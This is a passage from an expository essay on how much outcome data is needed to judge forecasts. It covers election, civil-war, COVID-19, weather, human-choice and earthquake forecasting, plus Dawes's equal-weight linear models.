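Someone who forecasts daily gets 240 outcomes in under a year, but 240 presidential elections take about 950 years. With 240 outcomes, the better forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead but only a 50% chance of being far enough ahead to pass the test. To pass it 80% of the time, she needs about 540 outcomes.

The table repeats the calculation for other rivals, still with a true chance of 70%.

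| Rival always says | Average gain per outcome | Standard deviation | Outcomes needed | In presidential elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.006 | 0.10 | 930 | 3,700 years |
| 60% | 0.022 | 0.20 | 240 | 950 years |
| 50% | 0.082 | 0.39 | 60 | 240 years |
| 99% | 0.78 | 1.72 | 14 | 56 years |

Halving the gap between two similar forecasters roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed to tell them apart. It takes far fewer outcomes to show that the rival who says 99% is overconfident, because he loses heavily every time the event fails to happen.

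### Presidential elections

*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) calculates how long it would take for a forecaster to have a 95% chance of having called more elections correctly than a pundit who tosses a coin. A forecaster who is right three times in four, as FiveThirtyEight was over four elections, needs 24 elections, or 96 years. One who is right 85% of the time needs 48 years, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 2,236. Telling two good forecasters apart takes even longer. If the favourite's true chance is always 89%, a forecaster who says 89% needs 2,588 years to reliably outperform one who says 85%.

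Each election also produces 51 results, counting the District of Columbia, but these add little information because forecasters tend to miss many states in the same direction in the same year, as Grimmer and colleagues point out. By the formula for correlated results, a correlation of 0.3 would make the 51 results equivalent to about 3.2 independent ones, and 3,000 counties would be equivalent to only 3.3. Collecting the 240 outcomes would then take about 300 years. Safe states help even less, because all serious forecasters agree about them.

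For a more realistic estimate, Grimmer and colleagues assumed that FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was correct and used it to simulate up to 1,000 elections. They measured how many elections it took to distinguish that model's forecast from four weaker ones.

| Rival forecast | Scored on each state's win probability | Scored on the error in predicted Electoral College votes |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's old 2016 forecast | 56 years | 156 years |
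| The Cycle | 68 years | 2,612 years |
| *The Economist* | 84 years | more than 4,000 years |
| PredictIt, a betting market | 88 years | 176 years |

By the paper's own figures, state results cut the wait for *The Economist* from millennia to 84 years, although its abstract claims that they "provide little additional leverage". Even 84 years is far too long to be useful, and the simulation assumed that neither the voters nor the models ever change.

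The statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on *The Economist*'s forecast, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that counting only wins and losses throws away most of the information, because forecasters also predict the size of the victory. Models that use the economy and incumbency correctly predicted the winners in 1984, 1988, 1992 and 1996, and none of those elections was a toss-up. He is right about pundits who treat elections as coin tosses. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote and a pundit expects 50%, both with a standard deviation of 2 points. After two such elections, the forecaster has a 95% chance of scoring better than the pundit.

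Vote shares help less when both forecasters are serious. If the two who gave the candidate a 70% and a 60% chance expect the same normal spread of errors around their predicted vote shares, their predictions differ by only 0.27 standard deviations. Scoring the vote share instead of the winner then reduces the number of elections needed from about 240 to about 150, which would still take 590 years.

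Gelman agrees that the record can't rank reasonable forecasts, but he thinks it can eliminate bad ones, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016. When she lost, a 99% forecast scored −4.6, while a 70% forecast would have scored −1.2. The overconfident forecaster would need about ten correct calls in a row to make up the difference. Berry (2024) argues in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* that forecasts which have survived many elections are likely to be informative. This is compatible with Gelman's view because a forecast can be clearly informative even if it isn't clearly better than its rivals.

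A close election provides very little evidence about which forecaster is better. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) reports that Nate Silver's final forecast in 2024 gave each candidate exactly 50%. His log score would therefore be −0.69 whoever won. A rival who gave the winner 60% would have scored only 0.18 higher.

Election forecasters also disagree about theory. *Fundamentals* models assume that voters reward or punish the party in power, largely for the state of the economy, and they make their predictions weeks or months ahead. Poll-based models use surveys taken up to the day before. Grimmer and colleagues compared their errors in predicting the two main parties' shares of the vote, in percentage points:

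| Election | Average of the fundamentals forecasts | Individual poll-based forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.07 | 0.20, 0.30 |
| 2012 | 1.32 | 0.70, 0.90 |
| 2016 | 0.59 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| 2020 | 0.09 | 0.35, 1.75, 2.10 |

After 2012, an analyst who chose by past accuracy would have picked the polls, but the fundamentals average did better in the next two elections. But the comparison favors the fundamentals, because averaging 10 to 16 forecasts lets their errors cancel, while each poll-based forecast is a single forecast. Over the four elections, the average errors were 1.0 and 0.9 points, so the record gives no reason to prefer either approach.

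### The dispute over civil wars

Researchers who forecast civil wars have argued about whether theory helps. *Forecasting Civil Wars* (Blair and Sambanis, 2020) starts from the poor record of several prominent theories at predicting conflict. Many of these theories explain wars by a country's income, terrain or type of government, which change too slowly to show when a war will start.

Blair and Sambanis instead built a small model from theories of how conflicts escalate. It uses what governments and their opponents have recently done to each other, taken from a database with more than 300 kinds of event, ranging from denying responsibility to ethnic cleansing. Most forecasters had combined these into broad indices of conflict and cooperation, which Blair and Sambanis thought too generic to capture what the theories predict. They reported that their model forecast the start of civil wars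 better than both models with less theory behind them and models of countries' slow-changing characteristics.

They measured accuracy with an *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic). A model estimates each country's risk of war in each period, and an analyst raises an alarm whenever the risk exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more *onsets*, or starts of wars, but causes more false alarms. The curve plots the share of onsets caught against the share of peaceful cases that set off an alarm, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen onset had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen peaceful case, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

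The curve rises by one step for each onset, so with few onsets it looks like a staircase. Blair and Sambanis smoothed their curves by assuming a mathematical shape. Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, found that the result depended entirely on this choice. When they used the unsmoothed curves and corrected several other choices they considered mistakes, some of the data-driven models beat the theory-based one.

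Smoothing can change which model scores best, as an invented example shows. Suppose five wars begin. For each war, the table gives the percentage of peaceful cases that each model ranked as less risky than that war.

| Model | War 1 | War 2 | War 3 | War 4 | War 5 | Area, unsmoothed | Area, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| B | 93 | 90 | 86 | 81 | 75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

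The unsmoothed area is just the average of the five percentages. A common way to smooth assumes that, on some scale, the risks of both the peaceful cases and the onsets follow bell curves. If the peaceful cases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on that scale, and the onsets have a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the area is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Model A's four good forecasts are far out in the tail of the bell curve, which raises $m$ a lot, although moving a war from the 99.5th to the 99.9th percentile barely affects the unsmoothed area. Model A therefore wins on the smoothed measure and loses on the unsmoothed one. Smoothing adds a functional form to the scoring, and with five wars that assumption can decide which forecasting model looks best.

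Blair and Sambanis (2021), in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?*, replied that smoothing is a minor and subjective technical choice. They extended their analysis and reported that their model did as well as or better than the alternatives across a range of measures and specifications. This is their best point, because a model that looks better only because of the measure chosen should not keep doing well under other measures. Their critics' best point is that most of the field uses the unsmoothed curve, on which the original finding reverses.

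Beger and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about the original claim. The unsmoothed curve needs no assumption about shape, so it is the more natural default, and a claim that one model is better should hold when that curve is used. "As well as or better" is also a weaker claim than Blair and Sambanis first made. But this reversal doesn't show that data-driven models are better either. By the usual approximation, an area under the curve of 0.85 calculated from ten onsets has a standard error of about 0.08, so a lead of a few hundredths is weak evidence that any model is better.

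Adding peaceful cases hardly helps. Suppose war begins in 1% of cases, one forecaster always says 1%, and another always says 2%. Ranking them by log score takes about 1,360 cases, and war begins in only about 14 of those.

Both sides of the dispute want to test theory by its predictions. Beger and colleagues thought this was more useful than pitting theory against machine learning, and Blair and Sambanis ended by urging forecasters to treat the value of theory as a hypothesis.

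### Leakage and the history of violence

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, checked 12 papers on predicting civil war and found errors only in the four that claimed complex machine learning beats logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. The errors involved *leakage*, where information from the test data reaches the model during training. For example, an analyst may fill in missing values using the whole data set before splitting it into training and test sets. After correction, the advantage of complex models disappeared in three of the papers and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in area under the curve in the fourth. Readers could not have found any of the errors from the papers alone.

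Theory can also look useful only because an analyst has left out a better predictor. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, forecast violence between communities in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders. They divided the region into squares about 55 km across, trained their models on data from 2012 to 2019, and forecast each quarter of 2020. They started with population and night-time lighting, then added variables from one theory in which environmental pressures such as drought cause the violence and another in which weak or distrusted government does.

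Each set of variables improved the forecasts, the environmental set more so. But when the models also included the history of violence in and around each square, neither set made any real difference. The results often varied more between repeated runs of one model than between models. Mittermaier and Gottwick think past violence already reflects the effects of drought and bad government. When they instead measured how much each set of variables contributed to the full model's predictions, the government variables contributed more than the environmental ones. The two methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which theory is stronger.

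A history of violence is least useful for predicting conflict in previously peaceful countries, where forecasts would be most valuable. Mueller and Rauh, in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, call such conflicts extremely hard to predict, and tried to improve the forecasts with 3.8 million newspaper articles. Christopher Blattman and his co-authors had two decades of detailed records from Colombia and Indonesia and hundreds of risk factors. Their models reliably found places with persistent violence but were poor at predicting new outbreaks. An overall accuracy figure can hide this weakness, because most of the correct predictions are of continuing violence.

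### The first wave of COVID-19

In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington began publishing forecasts of COVID-19 deaths for American states. Its first model assumed that total deaths follow a symmetric S-curve, so that daily deaths rise and fall along a bell curve, and did not describe how the virus spreads. IHME estimated the curve partly from places where the epidemic was further along, such as Wuhan.

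Fitting a bell curve to daily deaths before they peak is risky because a small change in the early counts can greatly change the forecast. A bell curve assumes that the growth factor from one week to the next shrinks by the same proportion every week. Suppose a state reports 10, 40 and 120 deaths a day in three successive weeks. The growth factors are 4 and 3, so the next ones should be 2.25, 1.69, 1.27 and 0.95, and deaths peak at about 577 a day in week six. If the second count had been 42 instead of 40, a 5% difference, the forecast peak would fall by nearly half, to about 308 a day, and come a week earlier. Borrowing the curve's shape from Wuhan makes the forecast more stable, but then its accuracy depends on whether New York's epidemic follows a similar course.

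Transmission models instead follow people as they move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Each infected person infects $R$ others on average, and cases grow while $R$ is above 1. Suppose a lockdown cuts $R$ from 2.5 to 0.9. Cases grew tenfold in about 2.5 rounds of infection before the lockdown, but they take about 22 rounds to fall by the same factor after it. The mechanism gives a good reason to doubt that the decline will mirror the rise. But the forecast also depends heavily on how far people will reduce their contacts, which the mechanism doesn't show.

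IHME's early forecasts of deaths were far too confident. *Learning as We Go* (2020) compared their 95% intervals with the deaths that each state reported. About 5% of the reported figures should have fallen outside the intervals, but 73% did on 30 March, 67% on 31 March, 76% on 1 April and 51% on 2 April. On 30 March, deaths were below the interval in 47% of states and above it in 26%.

Outcomes in different states during the same epidemic are not independent, but this matters less for detecting overconfidence than for ranking forecasters. Even if all the states together counted as only three independent outcomes, correct 95% intervals would have less than a 1% chance of missing at least two of the three.

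Transmission models did not clearly do better. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) examined forecasts for New York State, where outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals for 45.7% of the original IHME model's predictions for the last week of March. The study also tested a model by the data scientist Youyang Gu, which used machine learning to tune a transmission model. Its intervals did not achieve 95% coverage either, however far ahead it forecast. For a University of Texas model that fitted curves to deaths using mobile-phone data, outcomes fell outside the intervals 14.6% of the time one day ahead and 67.5% of the time fourteen days ahead.

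The choice of death count also affected the comparison. In one test, most models came within 10% of the reported deaths no more than 30% of the time. The IHME model exceeded 30% when the study used the Johns Hopkins University count, and a model from Los Alamos National Laboratory did so with the *New York Times* count. A few weeks of deaths in one state were too little data to show whether curve fitting or transmission modelling was better, and IHME added a transmission component to its model in May 2020.

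### What the US Forecast Hub found

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Teams submitted forecasts before the outcomes occurred. By May 2022 the Hub had collected forecasts from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week the Hub combined the latest forecasts into a single *ensemble* forecast.

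*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on short-term forecasts of weekly deaths in 55 locations over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Accuracy varied a lot between models, and the same model could do well at one time and badly at another. The ensemble was more consistent, and more accurate overall than every model that contributed to it.

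This is good evidence for combining models when nobody knows which will do best next. The ensemble let the Hub benefit from good models without first identifying them. The models' assumptions also differed widely. Only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period, while others continued current trends.

The evidence is weaker than one might expect from 556,050 individual predictions. The 79 weeks covered the end of the spring wave, a late-summer rise in some places, the large winter surge and the Delta wave, so the models faced only a few major turning points. The evaluation also covered only short-term forecasts, so it provides little evidence about whether an average of models could have predicted in March 2020 how many people would die by the following winter.

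### Rejecting is easier than ranking

In all three fields, a short record could expose forecasts that were badly wrong or far too confident, but could not reliably rank the reasonable ones. A forecaster with few outcomes should therefore use the record to rule out bad forecasts, but should not rely on how it ranks the rest. She can combine the remaining forecasts, as the Forecast Hub did, or prefer one because it is supported by a theory that has passed tests elsewhere.

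When there are few outcomes, the choice of scoring measure can also decide the winner. Election forecasters can score winners, vote shares or states, conflict forecasters can smooth their curves or not, and epidemic forecasters can use either of two death counts. Reasonable measures of the same skill would usually agree on any large difference if there were thousands of independent outcomes, but they often won't with only a dozen. Analysts should therefore choose the measure before they see the results and treat a lead that disappears under another reasonable measure as a tie.

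## Many outcomes: weather, human choices and forecasts outside the range of the data

Weather forecasters have a long record of forecasts checked against outcomes, which election and conflict forecasters lack. They issue forecasts for the whole globe several times a day and learn within days how good each one was. If enough outcomes made theory unnecessary, weather forecasting should be among the first fields where that happened.

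The braking example suggests that the answer depends on how far the forecast is from the data. Suppose the engineer repeats her four tests 1,000 times. Random error now hardly matters, so any method that is flexible enough will predict new stopping distances at the test speeds very well. At 40 metres per second, the true distance is 100 metres, but the straight line predicts 59 ± 0.2 metres. A decision tree, which averages the most similar past cases, predicts 25 metres, the average at the fastest test speed. The cubic predicts 100 ± 12 metres, but only because the true law happens to be a special case of a cubic. The extra tests have made the wrong forecasts more precise but no more accurate, so the number of outcomes and the distance of a forecast from the data are separate issues.

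### Two ways to forecast the weather

To make a physics-based forecast, forecasters first estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining new observations with a recent forecast. A computer then solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, one short step at a time. The best-known model of this kind is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The version in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a grid spacing of about 9 km, 137 layers and steps of 450 seconds, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. Forecasters also run the model about 50 times from slightly different starting points. The spread of the forecasts in this *ensemble* indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

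A learned forecast uses a neural network instead of equations of motion. Its developers train the network to turn the state of the atmosphere at one moment into the state six hours later, then feed each output back in to forecast further ahead. The training data usually come from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, or reconstruction of past weather, that ECMWF made by adjusting a physical model to fit old observations. The years from 1979 to 2015 supply about 54,000 six-hourly states.

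Physics-based models therefore produced the training data, and in most systems they still supply the starting point of each forecast. The success of learned models shows that a network can replace the equations when it has plenty of data that roughly satisfy them, but not that forecasters could have managed without physics.

### Forecasts for ordinary days

On most measures, learned models now forecast ordinary weather better than physics-based ones. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) tested ECMWF's learned model on the Northern Hemisphere's weather in 2023. In the medium range, it could forecast 12 to 24 hours further ahead than the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, with about the same accuracy. Its six-day forecast, for example, was about as accurate as the IFS's forecast for five to five and a half days ahead. ECMWF (2025) began running an ensemble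 version alongside the IFS in July 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on many measures, including surface temperature.

Wind near the ground is an exception. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared the two ensembles with observations from 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. The physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every range up to 15 days ahead. Correcting each ensemble for its past errors removed most of the gap, although the physics-based ensemble stayed ahead at short range. Polichtchouk and colleagues found a similar weakness. They think the probable causes are the learned model's coarser grid and the lack of observations of wind at that height in both training data sets. Even with 54,000 past states to learn from, a network can have poor data on the quantity it is used to forecast.

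### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, directly tested a learned model outside the range of its training data. They retrained FourCastNet, an early learned model, after deleting every training state in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Because stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. It also removed a quarter of the data overall, so for comparison they trained one version on all the data and another with a random quarter deleted but the strong cyclones kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting values.

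The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The two versions trained on data that included strong cyclones predicted the storms' intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, whereas the storms' pressures in ERA5 fell below 970. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts after a storm had already become stronger than anything in the training data, this version predicted that it would weaken.

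Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows how dangerous such an error could be. Its winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from each of the first two versions reached Category 5, but every forecast from the third stayed at about Category 3 for all five days. A forecaster could not have predicted this failure from the usual accuracy scores, because all three versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather and weaker cyclones.

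The training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals. They didn't help, probably because those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing moisture. But when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific, the model forecast strong cyclones there much better than the version trained without strong cyclones from any ocean. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on everything. A forecaster therefore needs some theory of what drives a storm to judge how far it is from her data, because she can't tell from its pressure or location alone.

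Adding a correct physical law to the network might not have solved the problem. In a real cyclone, pressure and wind are in balance outside the lowest layer of air. Forecasts from the full version and the version without strong cyclones broke this balance by similar amounts near the storm's centre, but the full version forecast the storms' strength much better. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples were the main problem. They tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather, but expect other learned models to have the same limitation.

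### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, on real record-breaking weather. A record was any temperature or wind value beyond those in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points, so the number of independent events was far smaller.

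The learned models mostly beat HRES, the single high-resolution run of the IFS, across all the weather of 2020. But on record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and the results for 2018 were similar. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

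Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, replied that the comparison was unfair. Developers train models like GraphCast to minimise squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature has a 70% chance of reaching 38 degrees and a 30% chance of reaching 42, and the record is 40. The average is 39.2, so a model that minimised squared error perfectly would never forecast a record here. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, and if the model has the odds right, 30% of its runs forecast a record.

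This objection explains why the learned models forecast too few records, but not why they had larger errors when records occurred. When the temperature reaches 42, a forecast of the average is 2.8 degrees too low. A single run that lands on 38 or 42 with the correct probabilities is either exactly right or 4 degrees too low, and its root-mean-square error is 3.3 degrees. HRES is a single run, so it must have had some other advantage, such as its finer grid. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was warmer than the average of the IFS ensemble for more than 80% of records, whereas a randomly chosen member of the ensemble should be warmer about half the time.

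The more useful part of the reply is a new test that compared ensembles with each other. Wessel and colleagues scored two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, on temperatures over land in 2022. They also scored the IFS ensemble after a standard statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019. The first two columns of figures show how much each ensemble improved on the uncorrected IFS three days ahead. The last column shows the share of heat records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, for forecasts made 12 hours to five days ahead.

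| Ensemble | Improvement, all temperatures | Improvement, occurrence of heat records | Records hotter than every forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | – | – | 39–45% |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned ensembles also forecast about the right number of records. The uncorrected IFS forecast too few, and the corrected version too many.

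These results depend partly on which weather dataset is used to score the forecasts. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. The figures in the table use the operational analysis, which the developers had also used in training. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the IFS was sometimes better at forecasting records. Readings from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent check. Against these readings, the learned ensembles improved on the IFS by 7% to 19% for records three to three and a half days ahead. This is good evidence that learned models can forecast record heat, although it covers only one year and one kind of extreme.

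It is also compatible with the cyclone experiment. London broke its heat record in July 2022, but such temperatures are common in hotter places, which are in the training data. A local record may therefore be closer to the training data than it looks, just as training on strong Atlantic cyclones helped with Pacific ones. A Category 5 cyclone was much further from the training data when the model had seen no strong tropical cyclones from any region.

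Results for recent cyclones depend on what is being forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that WeatherNext 2 forecast the positions of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the IFS ensemble did. But WeatherNext 2 and a version of WeatherGen tended to underestimate peak winds, which the IFS forecast more accurately. Sun and colleagues note that large-scale winds, which are not rare, mostly determine a cyclone's path. Pangu-Weather forecast tracks better overall than physics-based models between 2020 and 2024, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that it did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly.

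### Letting each method do what it does best

Learned models are better at predicting large-scale patterns and physics-based ones at predicting a storm's strength, so ECMWF's researchers combined them. Polichtchouk and colleagues ran the IFS but continuously pulled its temperatures and large-scale rotation of air towards a learned forecast. They did this only for patterns more than about 2,000 km across and let the physics determine everything smaller. This resembles the third position's weighting of theory and data, except that the weight differs by scale.

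They tested the hybrid on forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026. Its forecasts stayed accurate 12 to 18 hours further ahead than those of the ordinary IFS outside the tropics, and up to a day and a half further ahead within them. The number of very poor six-day forecasts fell from six to three in Europe, from fourteen to nine in North America and from twelve to five in East Asia. Cyclone position errors shrank by up to about 50 km, while forecasts of storm strength were about as good as those of the IFS.

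The purely learned model was still about a day better than the hybrid in the tropics. The hybrid's forecasts were also up to 10% less accurate when the final stage of training for its learned part used data only up to 2020 instead of 2023, though they still beat the ordinary IFS. The learned model alone may be the better choice for a forecaster who cares only about average accuracy, while the hybrid makes most sense for someone who also needs to know how strong a cyclone will be.

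### Predicting choices between gambles

Researchers who study human choice can also collect thousands of outcomes cheaply, by asking people to choose between gambles. Their theories are much less exact than atmospheric physics. *Expected utility* theory assumes that people weigh the value of each prize by its probability. *Prospect theory* holds that they overweight small probabilities and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains.

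*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Joshua Peterson and colleagues, 2021) reports what was then the largest experiment of this kind. Established theories predicted choices better than flexible neural networks when both were fitted to a small part of the data, but the networks did better with much more data. The trade-off between bias and variance would suggest this result, because a theory with a few parameters soon stops improving as data are added, while a network continues to improve.

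Bourgin and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, had already used a theory to help with scarce data. They trained a network on artificial choices generated from an existing psychological model, then continued training it on a small set of real choices. The network first imitated the theory, then moved away from it where people behaved differently. It predicted better than earlier methods on two standard data sets. Bourgin and colleagues also collected more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 problems, and the training on artificial choices helped less as the number of real choices grew. Economists had used artificial data from a theory in much the same way to stabilise their vector autoregressions.

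Both studies tested their models on choices similar to those used for training. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) also tested models on data from a different group of people in a different experiment. The models predicted *certainty equivalents*, meaning the sure sum that a person considers as good as a given gamble. When the training and test data came from the same group, two machine-learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression, were slightly more accurate than expected utility and prospect theory for most groups. Across groups, the economic models were more reliable. The ranges of likely error overlapped, but those of the machine-learning methods were wider and extended to much larger errors.

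Suppose, for example, that people in the first experiment value a 50% chance of $100 at $42, which fits a theory in which the value of a prize grows with its size raised to the power 0.8. The second experiment offers a 50% chance of $1,000, which the theory predicts people will value at $420. A random forest averages answers from the first experiment, so if no prize there exceeded $100, it can't predict more than about $100. If people are more cautious with large sums and actually value the gamble at $300, the theory is wrong by $120 and the forest by at least $200. The theory predicts better, even though it is false, because its error grows more slowly outside the range of the data.

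### Earthquakes

Seismologists have large catalogues of earthquakes, but neither physics nor neural networks have made their simple statistical models obsolete. The standard one is the *epidemic-type aftershock sequence* (ETAS) model. It treats earthquakes somewhat like infections, because each can trigger others, which can trigger more. Leaving out location, the expected rate of earthquakes at time $t$ is

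$$r(t) = \mu + \sum_i \frac{K e^{\alpha(m_i-m_0)}}{(t-t_i+c)^p}$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant background rate, and the sum covers every earlier earthquake, which has time $t_i$ and magnitude $m_i$. The smallest magnitude in the catalogue is $m_0$, and the data determine $K$, $\alpha$, $c$ and $p$. Larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks, which become rarer with time. If $p$ is 1 and $c$ is negligible, an earthquake that directly triggers aftershocks at a rate of 100 per day after one day triggers them at 10 per day after ten days.

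*EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, 2024) compared ETAS with five neural networks designed to forecast the times of events. None did better than ETAS. Earlier tests had been more favourable to such networks, but those tests leaked test data into the training data, left out the region's largest earthquake sequence and didn't include the best models that seismologists use.

ETAS probably does well because its equations already contain regularities that a network would have to discover. Those regularities came from earthquake records, and they describe how aftershocks fade without explaining why. A fuller physical theory is hard to use because earthquakes release stress on faults, and seismologists can't measure that stress deep underground. They therefore lack the accurate starting point that weather forecasters get from observations.

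A large catalogue also contains few of the large earthquakes that matter most. Earthquakes typically become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. Of 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, about ten would reach magnitude 6 and only about one would reach magnitude 7.

### Using many outcomes to test an extrapolation

More data can't make a distant forecast safe, but it makes a model's failure outside the range of its data easier to detect. When the engineer had one test at each speed, random scatter hid the straight line's failure at the held-out fastest speed. With 1,000 tests at each speed, the failure is obvious because the scatter falls to about 0.12 metres, far less than the average miss of 3.3 metres.

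Sun and colleagues did the same with cyclones, and Andrews and colleagues with groups of people. Both teams held out a whole category of outcomes instead of a random sample. An analyst with enough data should do this whenever she is forecasting conditions more extreme than those on record, since ordinary cross-validation can't reveal the problem. But the test is limited to recorded outcomes, so it can show whether a model trained on weak cyclones can forecast Category 5 storms, but not whether one trained on Category 5 storms can forecast a cyclone stronger than any yet observed.

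## What a thin theory can still supply

When a cyclone is stronger than any on record, forecasters can still rely on atmospheric physics. Psychologists, political scientists and AI evaluators have no theory of that quality, but they often know which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the outcome. Forecasts based on that knowledge alone can be quite good.

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In the simplest of his models, experts choose the variables and the sign of each effect. The forecaster then standardises the variables (measures each in standard deviations from its average) and adds them up with equal weights, without estimating any weights from outcomes.

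One of these models predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Among 42 couples, only two of the 30 happy ones argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy ones did. In two later groups of 27 and 28 couples, the difference correlated with how happy people said they were at 0.40 and 0.81.

Dawes also compared equal weights with human judges and with fitted weights. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes.

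| Outcome | Cases | Variables | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases | Best weights for the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades | 90 | 10 | 0.33, 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time, and better than fitted weights for both student outcomes. Even predictions made using random weights with the right signs had an average correlation of 0.39 with the faculty ratings, twice that of the admissions committee. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look at but combine the information badly. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how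 long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the doctors had recorded did.

### Why equal weights do so well

Suppose an outcome has a variance of 1 and depends on five uncorrelated, standardised variables, with true weights of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The true weights explain 22.5% of the variance and equal weights explain 20%, so using equal weights lowers the correlation between prediction and outcome only from 0.47 to 0.45, even though the largest true weight is three times the smallest. Dawes calls this insensitivity to the exact weights a "flat maximum".

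In practice the forecaster doesn't know the true weights. Estimating $k$ of them from $n$ observations adds about $k\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that the variables leave unexplained. With equal weights she estimates only one number, the overall size of the effect, which adds $\sigma^2/n$. She also accepts a bias of $(k-1)s^2$, where $s^2$ is the variance of the true weights around their average. Equal weights therefore predict better when

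$$n < \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

This is the courier firm's formula, applied to the theory that all the weights are equal. In the example, $\sigma^2 = 0.775$ and $s^2 = 0.00625$, so equal weights do better up to about 124 observations, or 25 per variable. If the true weights ran from 0 to 0.40 instead, equal weights would do better only up to about 28 observations.

### How much data fitted weights need

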